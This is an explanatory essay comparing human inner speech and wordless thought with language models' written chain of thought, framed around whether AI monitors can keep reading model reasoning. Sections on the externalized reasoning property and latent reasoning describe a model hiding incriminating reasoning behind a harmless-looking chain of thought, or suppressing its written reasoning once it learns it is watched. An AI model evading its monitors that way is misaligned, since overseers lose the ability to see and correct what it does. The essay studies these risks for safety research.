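# Human inner speech and wordless thought as evidence about whether capable AI must reason in words

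## Inner speech, wordless thought and a model's written reasoning

Inner speech is silently talking to oneself, as when someone runs through a shopping list or rehearses a phone call. People do some of their thinking this way and some without words, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued about which kind matters more. The argument now also bears on how AI is monitored. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, tackle hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly in ordinary language. AI companies run automated monitors over those steps to catch misbehavior. This works only as long as capable models do their hard thinking in text that people can read. Both those who expect models to keep doing so and those who doubt it cite the way people think.

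### Thinking with words and without them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines inner speech as belonging to a natural language, such as Japanese or American Sign Language, and as something a person can often notice in a way that nobody else can. It need not come in full sentences. Someone who finds their lost keys may think just "Here!", while someone weighing up a job offer may go through the considerations one sentence at a time. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, writing in the 1930s, thought inner speech grew out of conversation, with small children first talking aloud to themselves while they work on a puzzle and later doing so silently. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some people probably have no inner speech at all, though current methods are probably too crude to identify them.

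Wordless thought is harder to describe, and many people, including some who study consciousness professionally, believe it is impossible. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt collects reports of it by giving people a beeper and interviewing them about what they were experiencing when it went off. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, describe a woman they call Abigail, who is wondering whether her friend Julio will pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. Her thought is specifically about Julio, that car, that truck and this afternoon, yet she experiences no word "Julio", no word "truck" and no picture of either. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking.

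Another subject, Evelyn, was watching a commercial for one internet provider and wondering whether it was cheaper than another. In one short exchange she worded the thought four different ways, but its meaning stayed the same. People who report inner speech tend to stick to the same words, so this weakly suggests that Evelyn had no words in mind, though someone who had simply forgotten the words might also vary them. She also had several chances to say that the thought had come in words or pictures, and did not.

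Hurlburt and Akhter limit their claim to experience, and take no position on whether the word "truck" played a part in Abigail's thinking without her noticing. "Wordless thought" can mean that a person experiences no words or, in a stronger sense, that no language processing takes part in the thinking. Abigail's report is evidence only for the weaker sense. Some philosophers, including Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique, suggest that thoughts like Abigail's are inner speech that the speaker begins to produce but abandons at the earliest stage, when there is a message but no words for it yet. If they are right, Abigail experienced no words, but her thought still involved part of the process of producing speech.

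The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds that the voice in the head is only organized sound, and that thinking itself happens unconsciously in some other format. On that view, a person could have a steady inner monologue even though none of their thinking was in words.

Plato described thought as the soul's talk with itself, and the idea still has defenders such as the philosopher Christopher Gauker, who holds that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech. Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in a language, but an innate mental one that nobody speaks, often called Mentalese. If Fodor was right, inner speech can at most express thoughts that occur in Mentalese. Keith Frankish's view is somewhere in between. In Frankish's example, a person deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues silently asks, "What will it be like?" Memory automatically brings up an annoying colleague,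 and the next inner sentence is that he will probably be there. After more automatic processing, the person decides to stay at home. Frankish holds that the sentences break a large problem into pieces small enough for wordless processes to handle, which is close to how a language model uses its written steps.

### Working memory

A person who multiplies 47 by 6 in their head starts with 6 times 7, which is 42. They keep the 2 and hold the 4 in mind while they work out 6 times 4. Then 24 plus 4 makes 28, and the answer is 282. Working memory is the small store that holds the 4 for those few seconds. In the psychologist Alan Baddeley's influential account, people can keep words and numbers there by silently repeating them in the phonological loop.

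The philosopher Wade Munroe uses Baddeley's model to argue that inner speech can be an essential step in a calculation. If the phonological loop stores only the sound of the word "four", the person has to interpret that sound as the number four before adding it. The argument depends on Baddeley's model being correct, and it doesn't cover someone who pictures the digit or folds down four fingers.

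### How a language model writes

A language model has text in place of the silently repeated "four". Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then reworks these lists in a fixed order, from bottom to top. Within each layer, an operation called attention lets the numbers at one position in the text draw on what the layer below produced at earlier positions. At the top, the numbers at the last position give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks one. This run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. The system adds that token to the text, and the next forward pass starts at the bottom layer with the longer text as its input.

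Engineers fix the number of layers when they design a model, and the number normally stays the same however hard the question is. Alibaba's openly available model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, counts five operations per layer that have to happen one after another, which makes 470 for each token.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer or action. Its purpose is to give the model more computation, since each additional token adds some. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to writing out the working of a hard math problem, one intermediate result at a time. Researchers first used prompts to get models to reason this way. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, largely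 by rewarding good final answers without grading the chain of thought itself.

### Why a long chain of steps ends up in the text

Suppose a model has 100 layers and is working on a problem, such as tracing a computer program line by line, in which each step takes two layers and depends on the result of the step before. The model can complete at most 50 steps in one forward pass. Step 51 needs the result of step 50, which is in the top layer. The next forward pass starts at the bottom layer, which can't access that result because attention can read from earlier positions in the text but not from higher layers. Only the output token passes from the top layer to the bottom layer of the next pass, so the model has to put something about step 50 into the text to reach step 51.

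*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, centers its case for reading models' reasoning on the limited number of serial steps a model can do in one forward pass. Adding a hundred numbers takes few serial steps, because a model can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. A forward pass has plenty of room for work that splits up like this, but not for long chains of steps that each depend on the one before.

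Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of these operations that doesn't pass through anything a person could read, such as a token. For a standard transformer with L layers, a text of T tokens and D numbers per token, this depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so it depends far more on the number of layers than on the length of the text. For the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 that they analyzed, the depth is at most 11,662, and doubling the text raises that bound by 20.

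These figures are upper bounds, since the same computation might be arranged in a shallower way. The claim that some problems, unlike addition, can't be made shallow rests on conjectures that are widely believed but unproven.

The argument holds for standard transformers but weakens as designs depart from them. A model could feed the numbers from its top layer directly back into its bottom layer instead of a token. This would be latent reasoning (informally called "neuralese"), in which a model reasons in its internal numerical states and leaves no written trace. Its opaque depth could then grow with every step.

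A milder departure made news in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's model Astra runs some of its layers more than once per token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, wrote that the only readable output of such a "looped" transformer is its final answer. That claim is too strong when the number of loops is small and fixed. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice. It behaves much like a 44-layer model that reuses its weights, and it still puts out a readable token at the end of each full pass. OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Raschka wrote, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

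In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that opaque serial depth in openly available models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Models may still be doing more reasoning within the same depth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported that models with better initial training on text, or with certain design changes, reason better without a chain of thought. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

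### The externalized reasoning property

Korbak and colleagues call their conclusion the externalized reasoning property. They hold that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory", and that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought". By working memory they mean a store of intermediate results that the system can use in later reasoning. The repeated "four" serves the same purpose in mental arithmetic.

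The argument about layers supports only the half about working memory. It shows that something has to go into the text, but not that a person could make sense of it. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model might in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings that nobody could decode. They think current models don't do this because they are first trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a strong habit of using words as people do. In practice, they say, models tend to use the chain of thought much as humans use natural language. This is an observation about present models, and the words "by default" allow for the possibility that further training could change it.

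They also distinguish needing to think out loud from tending to. A model needs to when it can't do the task otherwise, like the 100-layer model stuck at step 50, and tends to when it writes out reasoning it could have skipped. Humans do both. Someone who murmurs "keys, wallet, phone" at the front door could probably manage in silence, while someone multiplying two four-digit numbers without paper might not. The difference matters a lot for monitoring because a tendency can fade. A training penalty on long chains of thought might be enough to remove it, or a model might suppress it after learning that someone was reading. A need is more reliable, but it lasts only as long as the task is too long for the forward pass.

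### Three claims inside one

The externalized reasoning property combines three claims, and one could be true while another is false. The store claim is that hard thinking needs somewhere to hold intermediate results. The language claim is that these results are held in natural language. The readability claim is that someone who reads the words learns what the thinker is really doing.

A market trader adding up a long bill can't keep every price in mind, so she needs to keep a running total somewhere, and the store claim is true of her. If she keeps the total on an abacus, the language claim is false, because beads are not words. If she murmurs it instead ("twenty-six, thirty-one, forty"), the language claim is true, and a customer who leans in can follow the sum. But the readability claim is false, because he can't learn by listening that she is charging him double for the fish, which she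 decided before she started to murmur.

The same failures can occur in language models. A model that does latent reasoning is like the trader with the abacus. It still needs a store, but a hidden one. Korbak and colleagues raise a case like the murmuring trader, in which the chain of thought contains only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part happens inside the forward passes. A chain of thought that later training has made illegible is a borderline case. Sheffield and colleagues still count it as rooted in natural language if the model first learned its tokens from human-understandable material. Whether it is a failure of the language claim or of the readability claim depends on how garbled a text can get and still be English.

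*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists human thinking both as a reason to expect models to stop reasoning in text and as a reason to expect them to continue. Part of the difficulty is that a piece of human evidence can bear on one of the three claims but not the others. Abigail's wondering about the truck, if she described it correctly, counts against the idea that people always experience their thoughts in words. It doesn't show whether she needed a store, and the thought was too simple to strain one. The following sections consider which claim each kind of evidence bears on, beginning with what people report when a beeper interrupts them.

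## How often people report thinking in words

The psychologist Bernard Baars wrote in 2003 that people talk to themselves at every moment of the waking day. Hurlburt, who used a beeper to sample people's thoughts, thinks the average is closer to a quarter of waking moments and that some people hardly ever do it. Much of the difference comes from how researchers ask the question.

### A beep, a note and an interview

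Hurlburt's method is called descriptive experience sampling. A volunteer carries a beeper that goes off at random during an ordinary day. At each beep, the volunteer tries to catch whatever was in their experience in the last instant before the sound, then jots down notes. Each day's sampling consists of about six beeps over about three hours. Within 24 hours, the volunteer goes through the notes with interviewers, who, according to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, always start by asking, "What, if anything, was present in your experience at the moment of the beep?" One interviewer writes up each moment and the others check the write-up. The volunteer then repeats the process, typically on three to eight more days.

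The extra interview days are largely training. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, describe a typical first interview. The participant reports that she was saying something to herself. When pressed for details, she changes this to "thinking" it, then hedges, and finally admits that she doesn't know. The interviewers don't decide for her whether there were words. They treat the conversation as practice, and participants are usually more confident about their experience on later days.

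Because the beeps are random, participants can't choose moments that fit their idea of themselves. The interviewers also never set out to study inner speech in particular. They discuss it only if it was present at the beep, because they expect that people who knew they were in a study of inner speech would report more of it.

### Thirty students

The main figures come from a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt. They gave 407 students at a large urban university a checklist of psychological symptoms. To get a fair cross-section, they split the students into ten bands by score and drew three at random from each. These 30 students each sampled about ten moments over three days.

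Five kinds of experience came up often: inner speech, inner seeing (mental pictures), unsymbolized thinking, feelings and sensory awareness. Sensory awareness means attending to a sensory quality for its own sake, as when a man dialing his phone is absorbed in the shiny blue of its case. Each kind was present in roughly a quarter of the moments, and one moment could contain several. Inner speech was present in 26% of moments, but individual students ranged from 0% to 75%, and five of the 30 reported none. Unsymbolized thinking was present in 22% of moments. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, give its range as 0% to 80%, with a quarter of the students reporting none.

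Ten moments per student is a small enough sample for chance to affect the results. If every student had inner speech exactly 26% of the time, about one in twenty, or one or two of the 30, would still report none in all ten moments. Five reported none and another student reached 75%, so the students probably do differ. But this doesn't show that any of the five lacks inner speech altogether, because someone who has it a tenth of the time has about one chance in three of reporting none in ten moments.

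A 2010 study by Mihelic used the same method with 21 more people, six of whom reported no inner speech. Across the two studies, people reported inner speech at an average of 23% of beeps, with a median of 20%. Some people report it far more often. A participant whom Hurlburt and colleagues call Fayth had inner speech at 17 of her 18 beeps. At one of them, she was straightening her hair and silently telling herself "This year can still be better."

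### Why questionnaires give higher figures

Because a questionnaire takes much less time than days of interviews, Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019) wrote one that covers the same five kinds of experience, published in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*. Respondents mark a point on a line from "Never" to "Always" in answer to questions such as "How frequently do you talk to yourself in your inner voice?" The 260 students who filled it in put inner speech at 68% on average and unsymbolized thinking at 38%. Their averages for the five kinds add up to more than 300%. Taken literally, this means the average student had more than three of the five going on at any moment, whereas beeper studies find little more than one.

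Those 260 were a different group from the students who had carried beepers. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods directly in three studies and found that questionnaires gave frequencies "from 2 to 4 times as high" as beepers did.

The same 260 students also filled in an older questionnaire, the Self-Talk Scale, which came out at 67%, almost identical to the new one. This agreement offers little reassurance, because the Self-Talk Scale covers how often people talk to themselves, silently or aloud, in particular situations, such as when they should have done something differently. It doesn't measure how often those situations arise, so there is no good reason for its percentage to match a share of waking moments. Perhaps both figures mostly reflect a general belief that one talks to oneself a lot. *Relations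 among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* mentions a similar pattern for other traits and behaviors, which people often overestimate when asked in general terms rather than at particular moments.

Hurlburt and colleagues add that people who haven't had the training mistake other experiences for inner speech. They think the man absorbed in the blue phone case would probably have reported on the first day that he was saying the number to himself. Early on, participants also use "talking to myself" for a voice they only hear in their heads. Most find the difference obvious once an interviewer compares it to speaking into a tape recorder versus playing the tape back. Checking one's own mind doesn't help much either, because wondering "What am I experiencing now?" puts a sentence into one's head.

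Beeper studies can still produce high figures. In one from the late 1980s, Klinger and Cox found inner talk in about 75% of samples. But they asked people to report everything that had gone through their heads, from the latest thought back to the earliest they could remember well. That might cover a minute or more, and a person who has inner speech in a quarter of instants could easily have some in most minutes. So part of the difference between 75% and 26% may come from how much time each sample covered.

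When Hurlburt's group sampled the experience of 16 students as they read silently, only about 3% of the samples contained inner narration of the text. Reading requires language processing, so if the figure is right, people can process a great deal of language without experiencing inner speech. A report of thinking without words is therefore weak evidence that the thought involved no language processing.

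### Doubts about the interviews

*Comparing incomparables* criticizes the head-to-head comparison, objecting that the interview method doesn't record experience directly either. The researchers code the participant's recollection as the interviewers first understood it and then revised it among themselves. The interviewers discuss their interpretations with the participant, and the coders work independently, but they start from a description that the team has already agreed on.

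Hurlburt's group holds that participants need several days of training to notice their own wordless thoughts. A skeptic could say that several days with interviewers who believe in wordless thought could also teach people to report it, whether or not they have it. Nobody else can observe a participant's experience to settle the question.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers suspects that people who report unsymbolized thinking are using words or images without realizing it. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique have two answers. The same people report inner speech at other beeps, and it is unclear why they would notice the words only some of the time. They are also typically surprised to find thoughts without words, which would be odd if they were making up a story to suit their beliefs. Their surprise is good evidence that they don't arrive expecting wordless thought, but it doesn't rule out that they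 pick up the idea in the interviews.

Brain recordings give some support to people's reports of inner speech. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique cite Kühn and colleagues (2014), who found different brain activity for speaking silently and for hearing a voice in the mind. Hurlburt had already drawn that distinction from interviews alone. In the 2026 study *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, activity in the areas that control speech movements was higher when people reported louder inner speech. Neither result shows whether reports of unsymbolized thinking are accurate.

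Even if those reports are accurate, it is unclear what mental process produces the experience. One of Hurlburt's participants, Dorothy, was dragging her feet along a carpeted hall and thinking, without words, something like "Pick up your feet—it sounds like an old lady". She was sure that "it sounds" was closer to her thought than "I sound". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique argue that a thought with such a definite grammatical subject has probably already taken on the structure of English, which fits their view that unsymbolized thinking is inner speech abandoned before the words arrive. They admit that an innate mental language could mark the same difference. The interview may also have sharpened the distinction, since Dorothy had to describe her thought in English and could only compare one English sentence with another.

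### What inner speech is like

When people report inner speech, it is mostly like talking. Hurlburt and colleagues find that it usually comes in the person's own voice, with natural rhythm and intonation, and more often than not in full sentences. For example, Ellen, watching a police show, silently yells "Turn those sirens OFF!!" Angela, who has just spotted a new restaurant, thinks "Thai food!"

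Inner speech can take stranger forms. Sometimes a word is missing and there is a gap in its place, as in "I'd like a ... with cream cheese", where the speaker knows the gap means a bagel. Occasionally all the words are missing, and the person has only the rhythm of speaking and the gist of what they are saying. Unsymbolized thinking differs from this because it has no rhythm or sense of speech. One woman heard three copies of her own voice, slightly out of step, repeating "nice long time". A participant called Ephraim was silently saying "37" and had no idea what it referred to.

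The words in someone's head can be clear and still mislead, which bears on the readability claim. While Belinda waited for her turn in a conversation with friends, she silently said "Let's go to Burger King", but when she spoke, she said "Let's go to KFC". She had no sense of having changed her mind, and a few seconds later she was shocked. Someone who could hear her inner speech would have predicted the wrong restaurant. Hurlburt and colleagues report other cases in which people silently said yes and then said no aloud, also without feeling that they had changed their minds. These are anecdotes, and there is no count of how often inner speech predicts what people go on to do.

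In Vygotsky's theory, speech loses words as it develops from conversation into silent inner speech, which makes it harder to follow. He held that inner speech normally drops the subject and "consists of predicates only". A man waiting for a bus already knows what he is waiting for, so he thinks "Coming" instead of "The bus is coming".

The beeper studies don't support this. Hurlburt and colleagues find shortened inner speech relatively uncommon, and when people do shorten it, they are at least as likely to keep the subject and drop the rest, as Angela did. In 30 years, Hurlburt's group also found only a handful of people silently speaking in someone else's voice, though some of Vygotsky's followers expect inner speech to carry many traces of other people's voices. When people hold inner dialogues, they mostly speak both parts in their own voice or hear the other part.

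Other evidence fits Vygotsky better. In *Symbol Formation* (1963), the psychologists Heinz Werner and Bernard Kaplan compared descriptions that people wrote for themselves with descriptions they wrote for someone else. The notes for oneself were compact and full of private references that an outsider couldn't follow. But written notes, unlike inner speech, can be reread later, and people shorten them because they expect to remember what they meant.

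The two sides may also be counting differently. Hurlburt's group counts a moment as inner speech when the person experiences speaking, almost always with words. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique in effect propose that inner speech can shrink until no words are left. If so, Hurlburt's group would count its most condensed form as unsymbolized thinking, and the remaining inner speech would look less condensed than Vygotsky predicted.

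The psychologist Charles Fernyhough has developed Vygotsky's account by distinguishing condensed inner speech from an expanded form, which has full sentences and conversational give-and-take. The 2026 case study *A thought I can talk to* summarizes his view as saying that adults mostly use the condensed form and return to the expanded one when thinking gets difficult. If so, people's thinking would become more readable just when it gets hard, which would matter for the comparison with language models. The beeper evidence fits poorly with the claim that adults mostly use the condensed form, because people seem to use full sentences even while doing their hair. It provides little evidence about whether they return to the expanded form when thinking gets difficult.

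### People with little or no inner speech

People differ widely in how often they report inner speech, so Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested whether those who report little of it are worse at some tasks. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about their thinking, they recruited 46 who scored low on inner speech and 47 who scored high, with similar ages and education. They gave both groups four tasks that they thought inner speech might help with.

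In the memory task, participants saw five words one after another and typed them in order. With ordinary words, the high group put an average of 4.19 of the five in the right place, and the low group 3.69. Both groups did worse on words that sound alike, such as "bought", "taut" and "caught", and the low group again scored lower than the high group.

In the rhyme task, participants saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether the names rhymed. The high group was right on 92% of rhymes with similar spellings and the low group on 84%. On rhymes with different spellings, such as "drawer" and "door", the figures were 84% and 78%. The low group was also about a tenth of a second slower on average, which later papers tend to repeat, but in Nedergaard and Lupyan's own analysis the link between inner speech and speed was too weak to distinguish from chance.

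Two other tasks showed no difference between the groups. In one, participants alternated between adding 3 to a number and subtracting 3, in some rounds without a reminder of which came next. Earlier experiments suggested that people keep track by talking to themselves and do worse when something interferes with that. But the low group did about as well as the high group, with 93% correct against 95% when there was no reminder. In the other task, participants decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. Both groups took longer to tell apart two different dogs than a dog and a cat, and inner speech made no difference to this delay.

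Some participants with little inner speech kept track in other ways. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some tapped with the index finger for one kind of task and the middle finger for the other. They still needed to store which operation came next, but they could do it with their fingers. This is a small piece of evidence that reasoning needs a store, and against the claim that it needs language.

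Using words did seem to help people remember words. In the memory and rhyme tasks, the gap between the groups closed among participants who reported talking out loud. About equal numbers in each group did so, but participants chose whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution because the study had limited power to detect such interactions. The same caution applies to the two tasks that showed no difference. With 93 people, the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so inner speech may still help a little with switching between tasks.

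*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) describes a participant, T12, who seems to have used words to remember a sequence without being told to. T12 memorized three arrows in order and then moved a joystick in those directions. From recordings of T12's motor cortex, the researchers could tell better than chance which arrow was in each position. They think T12 was probably repeating something like "up right up". Someone else might have pictured the arrows.

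Nedergaard and Lupyan's proposed name for a lack of inner speech, "anendophasia", has drawn more criticism than their experiments. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that the differences between the groups are an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone has no inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan had already noted that many people in the low group reported some. Sampling can't easily settle whether such people exist, because being reasonably sure that someone has inner speech less than 1% of the time would take about 300 beeps without any, or 50 days with the beeper at six beeps a day.

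Hurlburt replied to both sides in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), arguing that anendophasia is "an experiential phenomenon, not a construct". Psychologists infer a construct, such as intelligence, from test scores and check new measures of it against other measures. An experience is either present or absent, and Hurlburt thinks the priority is to describe it faithfully. If he is right, rhyme judgments are the wrong kind of evidence for whether someone has an inner voice. They can still show whether having less inner speech affects performance, which is the more useful question for comparing people with machines.

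### What scientists recall

The most famous reports of wordless thought come from people much better at hard problems than the average student. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues how they worked and described their answers in a 1945 book. Albert Einstein wrote to him that words, written or spoken, didn't seem to play any role in his thinking. Einstein worked with signs and more or less clear images that he could call up and combine, and looked for words only later, with some effort. Hadamard reported that nearly all the mathematicians he had asked about in America also avoided words and mostly used vague images. George Pólya was one of the exceptions. He thought that the decisive idea was often tied to a well-turned word or sentence.

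This testimony is loose recollection. Einstein was summing up decades of work from memory, not reporting his thoughts when interrupted at random moments, and people's general impressions of their own inner speech can be off by a factor of two or more even when they concern present habits. People's explanations of how they reached an answer are also open to doubt more generally. Students' general impressions tend to overstate how much they think in words, so the same bias can't explain why Einstein and the mathematicians reported so few. But other biases might, since a mathematician could easily remember a striking image and forget an hour of muttering, especially when replying to a colleague who was writing a book on mathematical invention.

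Taken at face value, the letter is evidence against the language claim but not against the store claim, because images that a person can call up and recombine at will are a way of holding intermediate results.

### Ordinary moments and hard problems

The beeper mostly goes off while people are doing ordinary things, such as watching television, driving past a restaurant or looking at a toe. The 26% figure describes moments like these, not the share of difficult reasoning that people do in words. That share should rise with harder problems on Fernyhough's account and stay near zero on Einstein's.

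Sampling people while they worked on hard problems would help with that question, but it would still record only what they experience. To find out what role inner speech plays in thinking, researchers have to disrupt it and see which tasks people do worse on.

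## What people can still do when inner speech is blocked or number words are missing

Repeating "the" aloud makes it hard to silently go over a phone number, because both use the same speech system. Psychologists use this conflict to disrupt inner speech during a task, a method they call verbal interference. In its most common form, articulatory suppression, people keep repeating a word or syllable. Some experimenters use more demanding speech tasks, such as shadowing, in which people repeat a news broadcast word for word as they hear it.

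### How the comparison works

Doing two things at once makes people worse at most tasks, whether or not the tasks involve words. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* gives the example of drivers talking on the phone, who can drive as badly as drunk drivers. So a drop in performance under verbal interference doesn't show that the main task uses language. Experimenters also need to test people with an equally demanding wordless distraction, such as tapping out a pattern with one foot.

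These invented scores show how the comparison works. Each is the percentage of answers that people get right.

| Main task (invented scores) | No distraction | Tapping a pattern | Repeating a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a shopping list | 90 | 84 | 60 |
| Working out what a film character believes | 90 | 68 | 67 |
| Remembering positions on a grid | 90 | 62 | 83 |

People score 6 points lower on the shopping list when they tap and 30 points lower when they repeat a word, which suggests that they normally use words for it. On the film, tapping and repeating a word lower scores by about the same amount, so people probably do worse because they are distracted, and the scores are no evidence that words matter.

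The grid test helps rule out the possibility that the shopping-list scores only reflect tapping being easier than repeating a word. Tapping hurts memory for positions far more than repeating a word does, so it can't just be an easy task.

Even a clear result has limits. If verbal interference makes people worse at a task, they normally rely on inner speech for it, but they might learn to do it another way. If the interference makes no difference, they may not use inner speech for the task, or they may have switched to a substitute during the experiment.

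### Where words seem to help

Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2022), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 papers that used verbal interference with at least one control task, excluding clinical, neurological and developmental studies. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things that have ready names, remind themselves what to do, and do mental arithmetic, where it serves as a workspace. They found less evidence that it helps people work out what others believe, combine information from different senses, or reason about things with a lot of visual detail.

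Memory for words is the least controversial case. People tend to confuse words that sound alike even when they read them, which suggests that they turn the writing into silent speech. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, note that articulatory suppression typically removes this confusion for written words. The confusion often survives for words that people hear, because sounds seem to reach working memory without inner speech. Suppression therefore mainly stops people from putting new things into words and refreshing the words already in memory; it doesn't empty the verbal store. Researchers who study visual memory routinely have people repeat syllables while looking at pictures, to keep them from naming what they see.

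Names can also affect how people sort what they see. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. In an experiment by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues (2007), Russian speakers were quicker to tell two blues apart when the shades had different names. The advantage disappeared when they had to keep a string of digits in mind, but not when they did a spatial memory task. The words made a small difference to a judgment that people can make without them.

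People also use inner speech to remind themselves what to do next. In *The role of inner speech in task switching*, Emerson and Miyake (2003) had people alternate between adding and subtracting. Alternating is slower than repeating one operation, and the difference is called the switch cost. Articulatory suppression greatly increased the switch cost. Three further experiments varied the cues for which operation came next, the difficulty of the tasks, and the number of tasks people switched between. Only the cues affected how much suppression slowed switching. Emerson and Miyake concluded that people silently name the upcoming task to bring it to mind. People have less need to do this when a cue on the page already shows the task, so suppression then does little or no harm.

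Later researchers split the switch cost into two parts. One is the brief delay when people change from one task to the other. The other, the mixing cost, comes from keeping both tasks ready and slows people even when the task repeats. According to *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations*, most studies found that suppression raises the mixing cost but not the brief delay. Tapping doesn't raise the mixing cost, so the effect of suppression isn't just due to doing something else at the same time.

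*Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* reached a similar result without blocking inner speech. The experimenters recorded electrical activity from the muscles around the larynx and found that people used more inner speech when they had to keep track of the order of tasks themselves. Inner speech was also tied more closely to the mixing cost than to the momentary switch cost.

These findings seem to conflict with Nedergaard and Lupyan's finding that people with little inner speech alternated between adding and subtracting about as well as everyone else. Both could be true, because people who have had little inner speech for years have had time to find another kind of reminder, and some of them used their fingers. People whose inner speech is blocked for half an hour in a laboratory haven't had that time. Blocking inner speech may therefore make language look more necessary than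 it is.

Blocking inner speech also makes people worse at counting. *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1987 experiment by Robert Logie and Alan Baddeley in which people made errors in counting while rapidly repeating "the". They made far fewer while tapping a finger or listening to speech. But in a 2005 study by Lana Trick, alternating between two fingers disrupted counting substantially, as did alternating between two letters. Both tasks are harder than tapping one finger or repeating one letter. Some of the harm in counting experiments therefore comes from the difficulty of the second task rather than from blocked inner speech.

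### Where the evidence for language has weakened

Better controls have removed some well-known effects. Newton and de Villiers reported in 2007 that adults who were shadowing speech (repeating it as they heard it) failed a wordless test of whether they could follow someone else's false belief, while adults copying a rhythm passed. The result seemed to show that people need language to think about other minds, but copying the rhythm was probably just easier. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* recounts that Dungan and Saxe matched the two distractions better for difficulty and found that both impaired performance to a similar degree.

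In 1999 Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a small rectangular room with one colored wall, spun people around until they had lost their bearings, and asked them to find it. Diagonally opposite corners of such a room have the same shape, so people needed the colored wall to tell them apart. People who were shadowing speech, repeating it aloud as they heard it, chose the correct corner and the opposite one about equally often. They seemed unable to combine "left" with "the colored wall" without words. People copying a rhythm could still find the right corner.

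Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) then showed that the effect was fragile. It disappeared when they told people explicitly what the task would be, and also when they used a larger room. A spatial distraction impaired performance at least as much as shadowing did.

Chess is closer to what people usually mean by hard thinking, because choosing a move in a tactical position involves looking several moves ahead, and each imagined move depends on the one before. Robbins and colleagues tested players of widely varying strength in *Working Memory in Chess* (1996). Articulatory suppression did not affect how well players remembered briefly seen positions or how well they chose moves. Pressing keys in a set pattern, which occupies spatial memory, made them worse at both, as did producing random letters, which takes up general attention.

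The players evidently needed to store the positions they were imagining, and that store seems to have been mostly visual. This supports the store claim and counts against the language claim, at least for problems that a person can picture. The board also reduces how much a player has to remember, since a player who loses track can look down and start again from the current position.

In a few experiments on insight puzzles, interference even seems to help.

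### What repeating a syllable blocks

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, doubt that verbal interference can show that people reason in language. Their own evidence comes from brain scans and from two people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

One of their complaints is that many studies lack adequate controls. They want every study to include a wordless distraction as difficult as the verbal one, and to show that the verbal one reliably harms the main task more. The wordless distraction should also reliably harm some other task, as tapping harms memory for the grid in the invented scores, because otherwise it might be too easy to disturb anything.

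Perfect controls wouldn't answer their other objection. Repeating "la" mostly occupies brain areas that move the mouth and process speech sounds. It has much less effect on the language network, the mostly left-sided areas that respond when people understand or produce sentences. But theories that people think in language are mainly about words and grammar, so if someone does worse at a task while repeating "la", it is hard to know what that means for those theories.

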